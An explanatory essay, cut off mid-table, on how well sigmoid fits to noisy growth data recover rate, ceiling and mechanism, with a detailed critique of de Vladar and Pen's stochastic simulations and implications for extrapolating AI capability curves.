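# Do sigmoid fits to noisy growth data recover the underlying dynamics? What this means for extrapolating AI capability curves

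## Growth curves, sigmoids and the kinds of noise

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Researchers fit sigmoids to population growth, cumulative epidemic cases and the spread of new technologies, and forecasters extend the fitted curves into the future. The most common sigmoid is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed in 1838 as a model of population growth.

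Two data sets show what such a fit looks like. Pollett's *Populations Models* gives the curve 665/(1 + e^(4.16 − 0.531t)) for yeast growing in wort, with t in hours, based on measurements that T. Carlson published in 1913. For the sheep of Tasmania between 1818 and 1936, the curve is 1,670/(1 + e^(240.81 − 0.13125t)), in thousands of sheep, with t as the calendar year. If a curve of this kind fits with an R² above 0.99, meaning that it reproduces more than 99% of the variation in the data, what can we learn from the fit about the process that produced the data, and about its future?

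Analysts now fit exponentials and sigmoids to AI models' test scores and to the "time horizon" published by the research organisation METR (roughly, how long a task a model can complete), then read dates off the extended curves. If a near-perfect fit gives little information about the ceiling or the mechanism, they can't tell from the fit alone whether growth will slow or stay rapid.

### The logistic curve

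Let y be the size of the growing quantity. In logistic growth, y increases in proportion to itself, and the growth slows in proportion to how much of a ceiling L it has already reached:

dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L)

To solve the equation, divide both sides by y(1 − y/L) and use the identity 1/[y(1 − y/L)] = 1/y + 1/(L − y):

(1/y + 1/(L − y)) dy = k dt

Integrating both sides gives ln[y/(L − y)] = k(t − t₀), where t₀ is the constant of integration. Solving for y gives the curve itself:

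y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The logistic curve has three parameters. The rate k is the growth rate while the quantity is still small. The ceiling L is the level at which the curve flattens, which ecologists call the carrying capacity and mathematicians call the asymptote. The inflection point t₀ is the time when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, and in a logistic curve it falls where y reaches half the ceiling. The yeast curve has a rate of 0.531 per hour, a ceiling of 665 and an inflection point at 7.8 hours (4.16/0.531). The sheep curve has its inflection point in late 1834.

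With k = 1, L = 100 and t₀ = 0, the logistic curve compares with a pure exponential as follows:

| t | Logistic curve | Its growth per unit of time | Exponential, 100eᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −4 | 1.80 | 1.77 | 1.83 |
| −2 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 10.5 | 739 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 1.77 | 5,460 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 0.25 | 40,343 |

The logistic and exponential curves agree early on because, while y is small compared with L, the factor (1 − y/L) is close to 1. The equation then reduces to dy/dt ≈ ky, whose solution is an exponential. The exponential lies 1.8% above the logistic curve at t = −4 and 5% above it at t = −3. An observer with a handful of readings, each uncertain by 5%, could hardly tell the two apart before t = −3.

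The Gompertz curve, y = L exp(−αe^(−βt)), is another sigmoid with a ceiling L, but its relative growth rate falls linearly with the logarithm of y/L instead of with y/L, as in the logistic curve. Its inflection point is at about 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic curve, and it approaches the ceiling more gradually.

### Three aims of a fit

The yeast formula can serve as a description that compresses the measurements into three numbers. It can also serve as an estimate of the mechanism, if one reads 0.531 as the hourly rate at which unhindered yeast multiplies and 665 as the most the wort can support. Its third use is to forecast amounts that nobody has yet measured. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) similarly distinguished descriptive modelling, which summarises data compactly, from explanatory modelling, which tests causal hypotheses, and predictive modelling,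 which aims at new or future observations. She argued that researchers often mistake success at explanation for success at prediction.

A curve that passes close to the points is enough to describe the data, but estimating the mechanism also requires the right form of curve, and the choice of form can change the estimate a great deal. *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models* (2023) reports least-squares fits of three sigmoids to the same data from Lady Musgrave Reef in Australia. The estimated timescale of growth was 712 days with the Gompertz curve, 400 days with the logistic curve and 259 days with the Richards curve.

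The Richards curve replaces the braking factor (1 − y/L) with 1 − (y/L)^α, where a fourth parameter, α, controls how abruptly growth slows. *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023), which applies such curves to tumours, sets out the special cases. With α = 1 the curve is logistic, and as α shrinks towards zero it becomes the Gompertz curve. As α grows without limit, the curve becomes an exponential that stops abruptly at the ceiling, so its early part does not depend on the ceiling. Choosing one form does not remove the difficulty. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) notes that, in models of epidemic growth, some parameters can remain more uncertain than others even when the fitted curve closely matches the observations.

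Shmueli splits the expected squared error of a prediction into the variance of the outcome itself, the squared bias from using the wrong form of curve, and the variance from estimating the parameters on a limited sample. A scientist looking for the mechanism tries to minimize the bias, while a forecaster tries to minimize the total and will sometimes do better with a simple curve of the wrong form. For example, early in logistic growth, a plain exponential may predict the next reading better than a logistic curve, because the data barely constrain the logistic curve's ceiling.

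That does not make the exponential a good guide to much later readings. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) contrasts forecasting with "backcasting", which means fitting a curve to a record that is already complete. A forecaster has only the early part of the record, not a random sample of it. Many of the impressive sigmoid fits in the literature are backcasts.

### Process noise and measurement noise

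Real data scatter around any smooth curve for two reasons. Process noise is randomness in the growth itself, so its effects carry into the future. Measurement noise is error in the reading, which leaves the quantity unchanged. *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (Auger-Méthé, Newman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fish stock, where chance in births and deaths changes the number of fish, while an incomplete survey changes only the count.

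A stock of 1,000 fish that grows by 10% a year will, if undisturbed, reach 1,100, 1,210 and 1,331 in the next three years. If a harsh winter kills 110 fish in the first year, the numbers become 990, 1,089 and 1,198, and the stock stays 10% below its undisturbed level as long as it keeps growing at that rate. If instead the first survey misses 110 fish, the counts are 990, 1,210 and 1,331. The first count is the same in both cases, so the later counts are needed to tell the two kinds of noise apart.

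The survey error shows in the rebound from measured growth of −1% in one year to +22% in the next. More generally, *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (2025) explains that when errors in counts are additive on a logarithmic scale, measurement noise makes measured growth rates more variable and makes a low rate tend to follow a high one, but doesn't bias the average. The paper also warns that a short series may contain too little information to separate measurement noise from process noise. This makes forecasting harder because process noise accumulates. Each year's shock adds to the earlier ones, so the range of possible futures widens as the forecast extends further ahead.

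### Additive and multiplicative noise

Noise also differs in how its size depends on the quantity it disturbs. Additive noise has the same typical size at every level. For example, a scale might be off by about 5 grams whether the load weighs 10 grams or 1,000. Multiplicative noise grows in proportion to the quantity. An instrument with a typical error of 5% is off by about half a gram at 10 grams and about 50 grams at 1,000. An additive error turns y into y + ε, and a multiplicative one turns it into y(1 + ε).

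Some noise grows as a power of the quantity it affects. When chance affects each birth and death separately, the variance of a population grows in proportion to its size, so the typical deviation grows with the square root of its size. If that deviation is 10 animals in a population of 100, or 10%, it is 100 animals in a population of 10,000, or 1%.

Either source of noise can take either form. A model of North American duck numbers that Auger-Méthé and colleagues describe contains one of each:

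zₜ = zₜ₋₁ exp(β₀ + β₁zₜ₋₁ + εₜ)

yₜ = zₜ + ηₜ

Here zₜ is the true number of ducks in year t and yₜ is the estimate from an aerial count. The parameter β₁ is zero or negative. When it is negative, growth slows as the ducks become more numerous, so the first equation is similar to the logistic equation but moves in yearly steps. The random term εₜ is multiplicative process noise. A value of −0.1 leaves the population about 10% smaller than it would otherwise have been, whatever its size, and the next year's growth starts from the reduced number. The term ηₜ is additive measurement noise, which affects only that year's estimate.

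### Fitting raw values or logarithms

Most people who fit a growth curve use least squares, which picks the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. This weights every squared gap equally, which is right only if errors have the same typical size everywhere. If some readings are known to be less exact than others, the statistically efficient method divides each squared gap by the error variance at that point.

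Fitting the logarithms assumes that errors have a constant size in ln y, which makes them a constant percentage of y, because adding 0.05 to a logarithm multiplies the quantity by about 1.05. The choice of scale therefore determines which points most influence the fit. On the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, a miss of 10% is 0.18 units at t = −4 and 9.8 units at t = 4. On the raw scale, the squared miss near the ceiling counts about 3,000 times as much as the early one, while on the log scale they count equally. A raw-scale fit thus depends mainly on the late points, which carry most of the information about the ceiling, and a log-scale fit gives more weight to the early points, which carry most of the information about the rate. But a log-scale fit is more sensitive to additive errors in small values, since an error of 5 units can halve a reading of 10 but hardly changes the logarithm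 of 1,000.

Power laws show most clearly how much this matters in practice. These are curves of the form y = axᵇ, which biologists use to relate quantities such as body size and metabolism. *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression* (Xiao, White and colleagues, 2011) examined 471 published data sets. Errors of constant percentage better described 69% of them, errors of constant size better described 17%, and the rest were undecided. For the metabolic rate of mammals, a widely discussed theory predicts an exponent of 0.75. The log-scale fit gave 0.74 and the raw-scale fit gave 0.91.

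The wrong choice can also spoil extrapolation. For *The Allometry of Coarse Root Biomass*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2013) dug up the roots of 159 trees in east China and fitted root mass to trunk diameter on both log and raw scales. They then used each fit to predict the root mass of 107 trees in Malaysia whose roots other researchers had weighed. The log-scale fit came within 9% of the true total. The raw-scale fit, which a few very large trees had dominated, fell 48% short. Neither study used sigmoids, so the percentages do not carry over to growth curves, but a few large values can dominate a raw-scale fit there too.

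Neither scale solves the problem of process noise. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, point out that fitting a deterministic curve by least squares in effect treats every departure from the curve as measurement noise. They simulated epidemics with random transmission and fitted deterministic models to them. When they used cumulative case counts, which trace an S-curve, their 99% confidence intervals contained the true transmission parameter only about 25% of the time. Much of this shortfall came from using cumulative counts, because an error in one week's count stays in every later total.

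### R² and significance

R² compares the gaps that a curve leaves with the gaps that a flat line at the average would leave:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps from the curve) / (sum of squared gaps from the mean)

An R² of 1 means that the curve passes through every point, and 0 means that it does no better than the flat line. Almost any rising curve fits growth data much better than the flat line does. For example, a straight line fitted to nine exact points from the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, at t = −4, −3 and so on up to 4, has an R² of 0.96, even though it has no ceiling or inflection point. Extended to t = 10, the line predicts 193, while the true value is just under 100.

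R² is even worse at telling one sigmoid from another. *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models* (Spiess and Neumeyer, 2010) started from one known sigmoid with 26 points, added random noise to make 2,000 data sets at each of six noise levels, and fitted nine different sigmoids to every set. Even at the highest level, where the noise was 4% of the range of the data, all nine had an average R² above 0.99 (after an adjustment for the number of parameters). Choosing the curve with the highest adjusted R² picked the true form 43% of the time at a low noise level and 35% at the highest. Using the corrected Akaike criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters more heavily, raised those rates to 82% and 49%. So even when a curve describes the data well enough to have an R² of 0.99, that is poor evidence that it is the right curve.

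A p-value is the probability of finding a relation at least as strong as the observed one if some null hypothesis were true. Researchers usually call a result "significant" when that probability is below 0.05. For a growth curve, the null hypothesis is typically that a parameter equals zero or that the quantity has no relation to time. A tiny p-value for the yeast curve would therefore show that the yeast grew, which was already obvious, but it would not favour the logistic curve over the Gompertz curve. Even a straight line fitted to the nine logistic points has a p-value below 0.0001, although it has the wrong shape.

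The usual p-value calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. Process noise violates this assumption because a population that falls behind one year is likely to be behind the next. The data therefore contain less independent evidence than the number of points suggests, and the p-value tends to be too small. In *Determinism, Noise, and Spurious Estimations in a Generalised Model of Population Growth* (2006), de Vladar and Pen fitted logistic curves to simulated populations with process noise. They obtained fits with R² above 0.995 and p below 0.001, but the fitted parameters were poor estimates of the ones used in the simulations.

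## A simulation in which noise produced near-perfect logistic curves

Most growth models, including the logistic, treat the growth rate as a function of population size. In *Density-Dependence as a Size-Independent Regulatory Mechanism*, de Vladar instead gave the growth rate its own equation. De Vladar and Pen then let the parameters of that equation fluctuate at random, simulated several thousand populations and fitted logistic curves to them. They had chosen each population's growth law, so they could compare the fitted parameters with the true ones, which is impossible with the yeast or sheep data.

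### A growth rate with its own equation

Let x be the size of the population and r its growth rate relative to its size. The model without noise is

dx/dt = xr

dr/dt = r(θr − ρ)

The upper equation only defines r. In the lower equation, ρ is a rate per unit of time, and θ is a dimensionless number that measures how strongly individuals affect one another's growth.

Setting θ = 1 gives the logistic curve. In logistic growth with ceiling L, r = ρ(1 − x/L). Differentiating gives dr/dt = −(ρ/L) dx/dt = −(ρx/L)r. Since ρx/L equals ρ − r, this becomes dr/dt = r(r − ρ), which is the lower equation with θ = 1. Other values of the two parameters give other well-known growth laws:

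| Growth law | ρ | θ | Growth rate r at size x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | 0 | constant |
| Power law | 0 | not 0 | proportional to x^θ |
| Logistic | positive | 1 | ρ(1 − x/L) |
| θ-logistic | positive | positive | (ρ/θ)(1 − (x/L)^θ) |
| Gompertz | positive | 0 | −ρ ln(x/L) |
| West (growth of organisms) | positive | −1/4 | 4ρ((L/x)^(1/4) − 1) |
| von Bertalanffy (growth of organisms) | positive | −1/3 | 3ρ((L/x)^(1/3) − 1) |

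The θ-logistic is the Richards curve with θ in place of α. When θ is positive, a very small population grows at the rate ρ/θ, and near the ceiling the growth rate decays at the rate ρ. The two rates are equal only in the logistic case.

The ceiling L is not a parameter of the two equations. Growth stops when r reaches zero, and it can do so at any population size. The ceiling therefore depends on the starting size x₀ and the starting growth rate r₀ as well as on ρ and θ:

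x∞ = x₀(1 − θr₀/ρ)^(−1/θ)

With ρ = θ = 1 and a starting size of 1, small changes in the starting rate make a very large difference:

| Starting growth rate | Outcome without noise |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | levels off at 2 |
| 0.9 | levels off at 10 |
| 0.99 | levels off at 100 |
| 0.999 | levels off at 1,000 |
| 1 | grows exponentially for ever |
| 1.1 | becomes infinite at t = 2.4 |

### Noise in the parameters

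De Vladar and Pen reasoned that ρ and θ summarise many genetic and environmental influences, which vary. They therefore replaced ρ with ρ + η₁ and θ with θ + η₂, where η₁ and η₂ are white noise, meaning that their values at different moments are independent. The growth-rate equation becomes

dr/dt = r(θr − ρ) − rη₁ + r²η₂

Both noise terms are multiplicative. In the growth rate, the noise in ρ is multiplied by r, so its effect halves when r halves. The noise in θ is multiplied by r², so its effect falls to a quarter. Both effects vanish as r approaches zero. The two terms are also process noise, because each shock changes the value of r from which later growth continues.

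The population size is the starting size multiplied by the exponential of all the growth so far:

x(t) = x₀ exp(∫r dt)

A very noisy process can produce a very smooth curve because population size accumulates growth over time, which smooths out fluctuations in the growth rate r. The growth rate also can't change sign, so a population that starts by growing never shrinks, and if r falls to zero, the population levels off. A logistic curve can fit many such curves closely.

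The same formula shows why the ceiling becomes random. For a population that starts at 1, accumulated growth of 2.3 gives a ceiling of 10, and 6.9 gives 1,000. Early noise that raises growth multiplies every later size, and nothing in the model brings the population back to the ceiling it would have had without noise.

### When growth dies out and when it continues

Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the strengths of the noise in ρ and in θ. De Vladar and Pen adopted the Itô convention, which evaluates r at the start of each small time step when working out the size of the next shock. Under that convention, the logarithm of r drifts at an average rate of

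θr − ρ − ½ε₁² − ½ε₂²r²

The two terms with ½ appear because proportional shocks lower a quantity's logarithm on average. For example, a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves 99% of the original.

To see where r spends its time, the authors derived its stationary distribution, the distribution that would persist if the process ran indefinitely. With independent noise in the two parameters, its density has a peak or a trough wherever

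2ε₂²r² − θr + (ρ + ε₁²) = 0

This quadratic equation has real solutions only if

θ²/(8ε₂²) ≥ ρ + ε₁²

This is condition (6) in the paper. It requires the interaction coefficient θ to be large enough, relative to its own noise, to outweigh ρ and the noise in ρ. For a growing population with positive θ, the condition separates three regimes.

If the condition fails, the density has no peak above zero and concentrates at zero. The growth rate falls to zero and the population stays at whatever size it has reached, which the authors call a "random carrying capacity".

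If the condition holds and ρ + ε₁² is positive, the density has a peak above zero as well as a pile-up at zero. The growth rate r hovers near the peak, and the population grows in bursts of different sizes. De Vladar and Pen describe this growth as unlimited, but the drift formula implies that it eventually stops if ρ is positive. When r is small, its logarithm drifts down at a rate of ρ + ½ε₁². Given unlimited time, a long enough run of shocks that lower r is certain to occur, after which r declines and does not recover.

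If ρ + ε₁² is negative, the pile-up at zero disappears. The growth rate fluctuates indefinitely around a positive level, and over long periods the population appears to grow exponentially.

In all three regimes, the density at high growth rates falls in proportion to r⁻⁴, whatever the values of ρ and θ. Populations that start with a negative growth rate either freeze at a lower random size or shrink to extinction at a random time.

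### How noise suppresses explosive growth

The last population in the table of starting rates becomes infinite at t = 2.4 without noise, but never does when θ is noisy. Mao, Marion and Renshaw had already proved a general version of this result for population size in *Environmental Brownian Noise Suppresses Explosions in Population Dynamics*. Under the law dx/dt = x(1 + x), for example, a population that starts at 0.5 becomes infinite at t = 1.1. If the coefficient of the x² term fluctuates, however slightly, the population never becomes infinite, with probability one. De Vladar and Pen applied the result to the growth rate, whose equation has the same quadratic form.

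In the drift formula, the term θr raises the logarithm of the growth rate, while −½ε₂²r² lowers it. The downward effect is larger once r exceeds 2θ/ε₂². With θ = 1, that level is 8 if the noise strength is 0.5 and 800 if it is 0.05. Weaker noise therefore still stops the growth rate from climbing, but at a higher level.

This effect depends on the Itô convention. The main alternative, the Stratonovich convention, uses the average of the values at the start and end of each step, which removes the terms with ½ from the drift of ln r. *Population explosion suppressed by noise* (Góra) shows that the barrier against explosion also disappears under the Stratonovich convention for a closely related equation.

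In *Population Growth in Random Environments*, Braumann argued that much of the dispute over the Itô and Stratonovich conventions is about terminology. When noise is proportional to population size, the "average growth rate" is an arithmetic mean in an Itô equation and a geometric mean in a Stratonovich equation. The two conventions give identical results once modellers account for this difference. But Braumann assumed that the population can't reach infinity, so his argument does not settle whether noise prevents an explosion.

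The exponential-looking regime therefore depends on a modelling choice that the paper does not justify. Random ceilings depend on it less because, if ρ is positive, a growth rate that is already small tends to fall toward zero under either convention.

Góra also found that simulations of such equations can mislead. The continuous equation keeps a population positive and finite, but his step-by-step simulations eventually produced negative or enormous values, even with about 65,000 steps per unit of time. De Vladar and Pen do not state their time step or numerical method, so their work is hard to repeat exactly.

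### The logistic and exponential fits

For their main illustration, de Vladar and Pen simulated one process several times in the regime where growth dies out. They set ρ = 1 and θ = 1, and gave both kinds of noise a strength of 0.5. Without noise, this population follows a logistic curve with a rate of 1 and a ceiling of 10.

The authors fitted a logistic curve to each simulated run by least squares, and every fit had an R² above 0.995. The fitted rates ranged from 0.8 to 1.5, and the fitted ceilings from 1 to 1,000. Another version of the paper gives 0.3 to 0.9 for the rates and 1 to 10,000 for the ceilings, so the exact limits deserve little weight. In both versions, the fitted ceilings for populations with identical parameters ranged over a factor of at least 1,000.

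The fitted ceilings were accurate for the populations themselves, because a curve that fits a levelled-off population that closely must have a ceiling near the size at which growth stopped. A fitted ceiling of 1,000 describes one population's history well, but it is a poor estimate of the ceiling of 10 that the growth law implies without noise.

To find out how much the fits reveal in general, the authors drew 250 pairs of values for ρ and θ, with ρ spread evenly between 0 and 2. They ran 30 simulations for each pair and fitted a logistic curve to each of the 7,500 results. The correlations were:

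| | True ρ | True θ | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted rate | 0.53 | 0.30 | |
| Fitted ceiling | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

A straight line relating the fitted rate to the true ρ had a slope of 0.37 and an R² of 0.29. Giving more weight to fits with smaller standard errors raised the R² only to 0.34, so the standard errors were little help in identifying the accurate estimates.

A last experiment used the regime of continuing growth, with ρ = −3 and θ = 2. Without noise, the growth rate would become infinite in a finite time. With noise, the populations grew so steadily that exponential curves fitted them with an R² above 0.998 and a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. The fitted growth rates agreed fairly well across realisations, ranging from 21.8 to 26.0, but an analyst who took the curves at face value would infer a constant growth rate, which the underlying law does not have.

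The printed noise strengths for this last experiment, 0.3 for ρ and 1.5 for θ, can't be right. In the long run ln r has no trend, so its drift must average zero. With the printed values, the mean growth rate can then be at most 2.7, about a tenth of the fitted rates. Swapping the two strengths raises the limit to 45, which is compatible with the fitted rates. A swap also fixes an example of the dying regime elsewhere in the paper, whose printed parameters satisfy condition (6) when they should violate it. The strengths given for the 7,500 simulations (1.0 for ρ and 0.1 for θ) may be swapped too. The main illustration used equal strengths, so a swap would not affect it.

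### How much information the fits contain

De Vladar and Pen concluded that the reconstructions are "totally spurious" and reflect no information about the process. This is too strong for the growth rate, because the fitted and true rates had a correlation of 0.53 across 7,500 simulations, which is some information, though not much. Guessing the middle value, 1, for every ρ would give a typical error of 0.58. Predicting ρ from the fitted rate with the best straight line reduces that to 0.49.

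The weak correlation has another cause besides noise. Every fit used a logistic curve, which has θ = 1, although the populations had many different values of θ. Such a fit would often return the wrong rate even without noise, because the early growth rate is ρ/θ and the late rate of decline is ρ, and a logistic curve uses one number for both. The correlation of 0.30 between the fitted rate and θ suggests that the choice of curve affected the estimates here, as it did with the coral data. Fits to noise-free curves with the same 250 pairs would have separated the two sources of error, but the paper does not report any.

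The paper also correlates individual fits, not the average of the 30 fits for each pair. Suppose that θ accounts for 9% of the variance in the fitted rates (the square of 0.30) and that all the remaining scatter is independent from one simulation to the next. Averaging the 30 fits would then raise the R² between fitted and true rates from 0.29 to about 0.7. On those assumptions, the fits contain usable information about the rate, but a single history contains little of it, which limits how closely any method can estimate the rate from the one history an analyst of real data usually has.

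The near-zero correlations for the ceiling are weaker evidence than they seem. The noise-free ceiling depends on the starting size and starting growth rate as well as on ρ and θ, and the relation is far from linear. With θ = 1, a starting size of 1 and a starting growth rate of 0.9, the ceiling is 1.8 when ρ = 2, 10 when ρ = 1 and 91 when ρ = 0.91. A few very large ceilings can bring an ordinary correlation coefficient close to zero even when the relation is exact. A fairer test would compare each fitted ceiling with the value that the formula for x∞ gives for that simulation.

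The main illustration does include this comparison for one set of parameters. The noise-free ceiling was 10 every time, while the fitted ceilings varied a thousandfold. That is better evidence for the authors' claim about ceilings than the table of correlations.

But the noise in that illustration was very strong. At a growth rate of 0.9, the deterministic part of the equation lowers r by about 0.009 over 0.1 units of time, while the typical random change over the same interval is about 0.19, about 20 times as large. If the noise were weak enough, a logistic fit to this population would recover both the rate and the ceiling. De Vladar and Pen do not report how their results change between these extremes.

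Góra's equations illustrate how strong noise can hide a difference between growth laws that is easy to see when noise is weak. He compared the logistic law, dx/dt = rx(1 − x), with the explosive law, dx/dt = rx(1 + x), where r is now a constant, and added noise of strength σ multiplied by x² to both. Without noise, the logistic population levels off and the explosive one becomes infinite, but with noise he found that the two had very similar stationary distributions. By his formula, when σ² is ten times r, the most likely population size is 0.20 under the logistic law and 0.25 under the explosive one. When σ² is a tenth of r, the two values are 0.85 and 5.9.

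### Where the noise enters

Multiplicative noise does not always make the ceiling random. Tenkès, Hollerbach and Kim (2017), in *Time-dependent probability density functions and information geometry*, studied a logistic model in which noise ξ disturbs the growth rate but leaves the ceiling as a fixed parameter:

dx/dt = (k + ξ)x(1 − x/L)

Its exact solution, under the Stratonovich convention, is a logistic curve with kt replaced by kt + W(t), where W(t) is the accumulated noise:

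x(t) = L / (1 + (L/x₀ − 1)e^(−kt − W(t)))

The noise speeds up or delays the population's progress along the curve, but since kt eventually outgrows W(t), almost every realisation ends near L. With strong noise, many populations stay near zero for a while before they rise. An analyst who waited for such a population to level off would find the right ceiling but could still misestimate the rate.

The two models are identical without noise when θ = 1, and both have multiplicative process noise. In Tenkès and colleagues' model, a growing population stops growing only at L, whereas in de Vladar and Pen's it can stop at any size. If an accident killed half of a population that had stopped growing in de Vladar and Pen's model, the survivors would stay at half the old number, because their growth rate would still be zero.

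That is hard to accept for yeast in a vessel with a fixed supply of sugar, because the survivors would have food to spare. It may be more plausible for growth that has no external limit and ends because whatever drives it fades. We therefore have only as much reason to believe in random ceilings as we have to believe that the quantity grows in this second way. Logistic curves fit both kinds of growth, so we can't use an R² of 0.995 to decide between them.

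De Vladar and Pen contrasted this with demographic noise, which comes from chance in individual births, deaths and migrations. Under demographic noise, they wrote, a population fluctuates around its ceiling, and an analyst can recover the deterministic part by averaging. Averaging works because the fluctuations are small relative to a large population, and the population keeps returning to its ceiling.

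Early chance events can still have a lasting effect when a population starts from a few individuals. *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models* (2023) describes earlier work showing that, for a broad class of models, this effect amounts to a random shift in time. If three of the first four infected people happen to infect nobody, the epidemic takes off later but then follows much the same curve. A sigmoid fitted to the whole epidemic would have a later inflection point but nearly the same rate and ceiling.

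Other work on noisy populations also gives reason not to generalize from one model. *Population size in stochastic discrete-time ecological dynamics* (2025) found that the effect of environmental fluctuations depends on the model, the parameter that fluctuates, and the choice of noise-free baseline. The choice of baseline is directly relevant to de Vladar and Pen, who compared the fitted ceilings with a noise-free ceiling that their noisy populations had no tendency to approach.

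De Vladar and Pen's paper appeared in *Physica A* in 2007, and there seems to be no published replication or rebuttal of its simulations. *The effects of environmental perturbation and measurement error* (2008) is the nearest comparison. It used simulations of the θ-logistic model to examine estimates of θ under both process noise and measurement noise, and it described its conclusions as "optimistic".

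## Why a close fit can say little about the growth rate, and what estimates it better

The logistic fits of de Vladar and Pen estimated growth rates poorly, partly because they used the wrong form of curve. But even with the right curve, a single noisy history contains limited information about the growth rate, however frequent the measurements.

### The limit set by a single history

When the growth rate r is small, the terms in r² in de Vladar and Pen's equation become negligible. The rest is geometric Brownian motion, in which r declines at an average relative rate of ρ while random shocks raise or lower it by a percentage of its current value:

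dr = −ρr dt + εr dW

Here ε is the strength of the noise in ρ, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Over a time T, W changes by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √T. Under the Itô convention, the logarithm of r follows

ln r(T) = ln r(0) − (ρ + ½ε²)T + εW(T)

An observer who could measure r exactly at the start and the end would therefore find a decay rate of

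[ln r(0) − ln r(T)]/T = ρ + ½ε² − εW(T)/T

Over many histories, this observed rate has a mean of ρ + ½ε² and a standard deviation of ε/√T. The observer can subtract ½ε² if they know the strength of the noise, but can't remove the random part.

Measuring more often over the same period T does not improve the estimate of ρ. If an observer takes 1,000 equally spaced readings, calculates a decay rate for each interval and averages the rates, every intermediate reading cancels, leaving the same total decline divided by T. The intermediate readings do improve the estimate of the noise strength, ε, which very dense data can determine almost exactly even when ρ remains uncertain. The typical error in an estimate of ε² from n intervals is a fraction √(2/n) of its value, or 4.5% for 1,000 intervals.

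The limit also applies when r is not small. In the full equation, information about ρ accumulates at a rate of 1/(ε₁² + ε₂²r²), which is at most 1/ε₁². The Cramér–Rao bound, a theorem about the smallest error an unbiased estimate can have, then implies that any such estimate of ρ has a standard deviation of at least ε₁/√T.

If ρ = 1, ε = 1 and T = 4, for example, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 95% of them fall between 0 and 2, even after the correction for ½ε². That is the whole range of de Vladar and Pen's true rates. The true rates had a standard deviation of 0.58, so the error from a single history would be nearly as large as the real differences between the populations. Estimates of this quality would have a correlation of 0.76 with the true rates, compared with 0.53 for the logistic fits. The two correlations are not strictly comparable, because de Vladar and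 Pen do not give the length of their simulations and may have swapped their noise strengths in print.

A longer window reduces the error, and so do more realisations. With N independent histories, the standard deviation becomes ε/√(NT):

| Number of histories | Length of each | Standard deviation of the estimated rate (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.22 |
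| 25 | 4 | 0.10 |

In practice, saturation limits the length of the window. If r has fallen to 0.1 in a population with ρ = 1 and ε = 1, its typical value four units of time later is 0.00025, and the population will on average grow by only another 0.025%. The growth rate still follows the same equation, but counts with an error of 1% can't detect growth that slow. Another ten years of counts on a plateau would therefore add little to T.

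### Why R² is high all the same

Series that accumulate random shocks can produce close but meaningless fits. In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule reported a correlation of 0.95 between the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate from 1866 to 1911. The two were correlated simply because both declined over that period. In 1974, the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks and regressed one on the other. A test that should find a false relation 5% of the time did so about 76% of the time.

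Regressing a random walk on time is closer to fitting a growth curve. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) reports that a random walk with no trend gives an average R² of about 0.44, regardless of the length of the record, and that the residuals have only about 14% as much variation as the original series. The two figures have different baselines, so the 14% doesn't contradict the 56% of variation that an R² of 0.44 leaves unexplained.

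For a long walk of duration T, the average squared distance is ε²T/2 from the starting point, ε²T/6 from the walk's own mean and ε²T/15 from the best straight line. The variation around the line is therefore 2/15, or 13%, of the variation around the starting point, close to Nelson and Kang's 14%. R² uses variation around the mean as its baseline, and the lines account for 60% of that variation when it is pooled across many walks. The average R² of individual walks is lower because the walks that wander furthest contribute most to the pooled variation, and straight lines tend to fit those walks best.

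Straight lines fit the running total of a random walk much more closely than they fit the walk itself. The same calculation now gives 13/14, so they reproduce 93% of the pooled variation. De Vladar and Pen's model smooths shocks twice in this way, first in the growth rate and then in the population size. A logistic curve has three adjustable parameters and the right general shape, so it can follow the resulting population sizes more closely than a straight line can.

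The usual standard errors greatly understate this uncertainty. Suppose ln r is a trend plus a random walk, and a straight line is fitted to n readings of it. Across repeated realizations of the walk, the fitted slope has a standard deviation of about 1.1ε/√T. The standard formula, which assumes independent errors, gives about 0.9ε/√(nT). With ε = 1, T = 4 and 100 readings, the true uncertainty is 0.55 and the reported uncertainty is 0.045. Taking 400 readings over the same period would halve the reported uncertainty but leave the true uncertainty unchanged.

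Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, developed the theory of such misapplied trends, which earlier researchers had mostly studied by simulation. Nelson and Kang found that a standard correction for correlated errors, the Cochrane–Orcutt procedure, only partly removed the bias toward finding a trend.

### Different mechanisms behind one average curve

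Averaging over many histories solves the problem of chance, but it can't reveal a mechanism that leaves no trace in the average. Simpson, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Process noise distinguishes between indistinguishable population dynamics*, simulated five models of a population that grows from 100 individuals towards a ceiling of 1,000:

| Model | What limits growth |
|---|---|
| Births only | The birth rate falls as the population grows |
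| Births and deaths | The birth rate falls, and the death rate is constant |
| Births, deaths and competition | Birth and death rates are constant, but pairs of individuals compete and one is destroyed |
| Births only, on a lattice | Offspring need an empty neighbouring site |
| Births and deaths, on a lattice | Offspring need an empty neighbouring site, and the death rate is constant |

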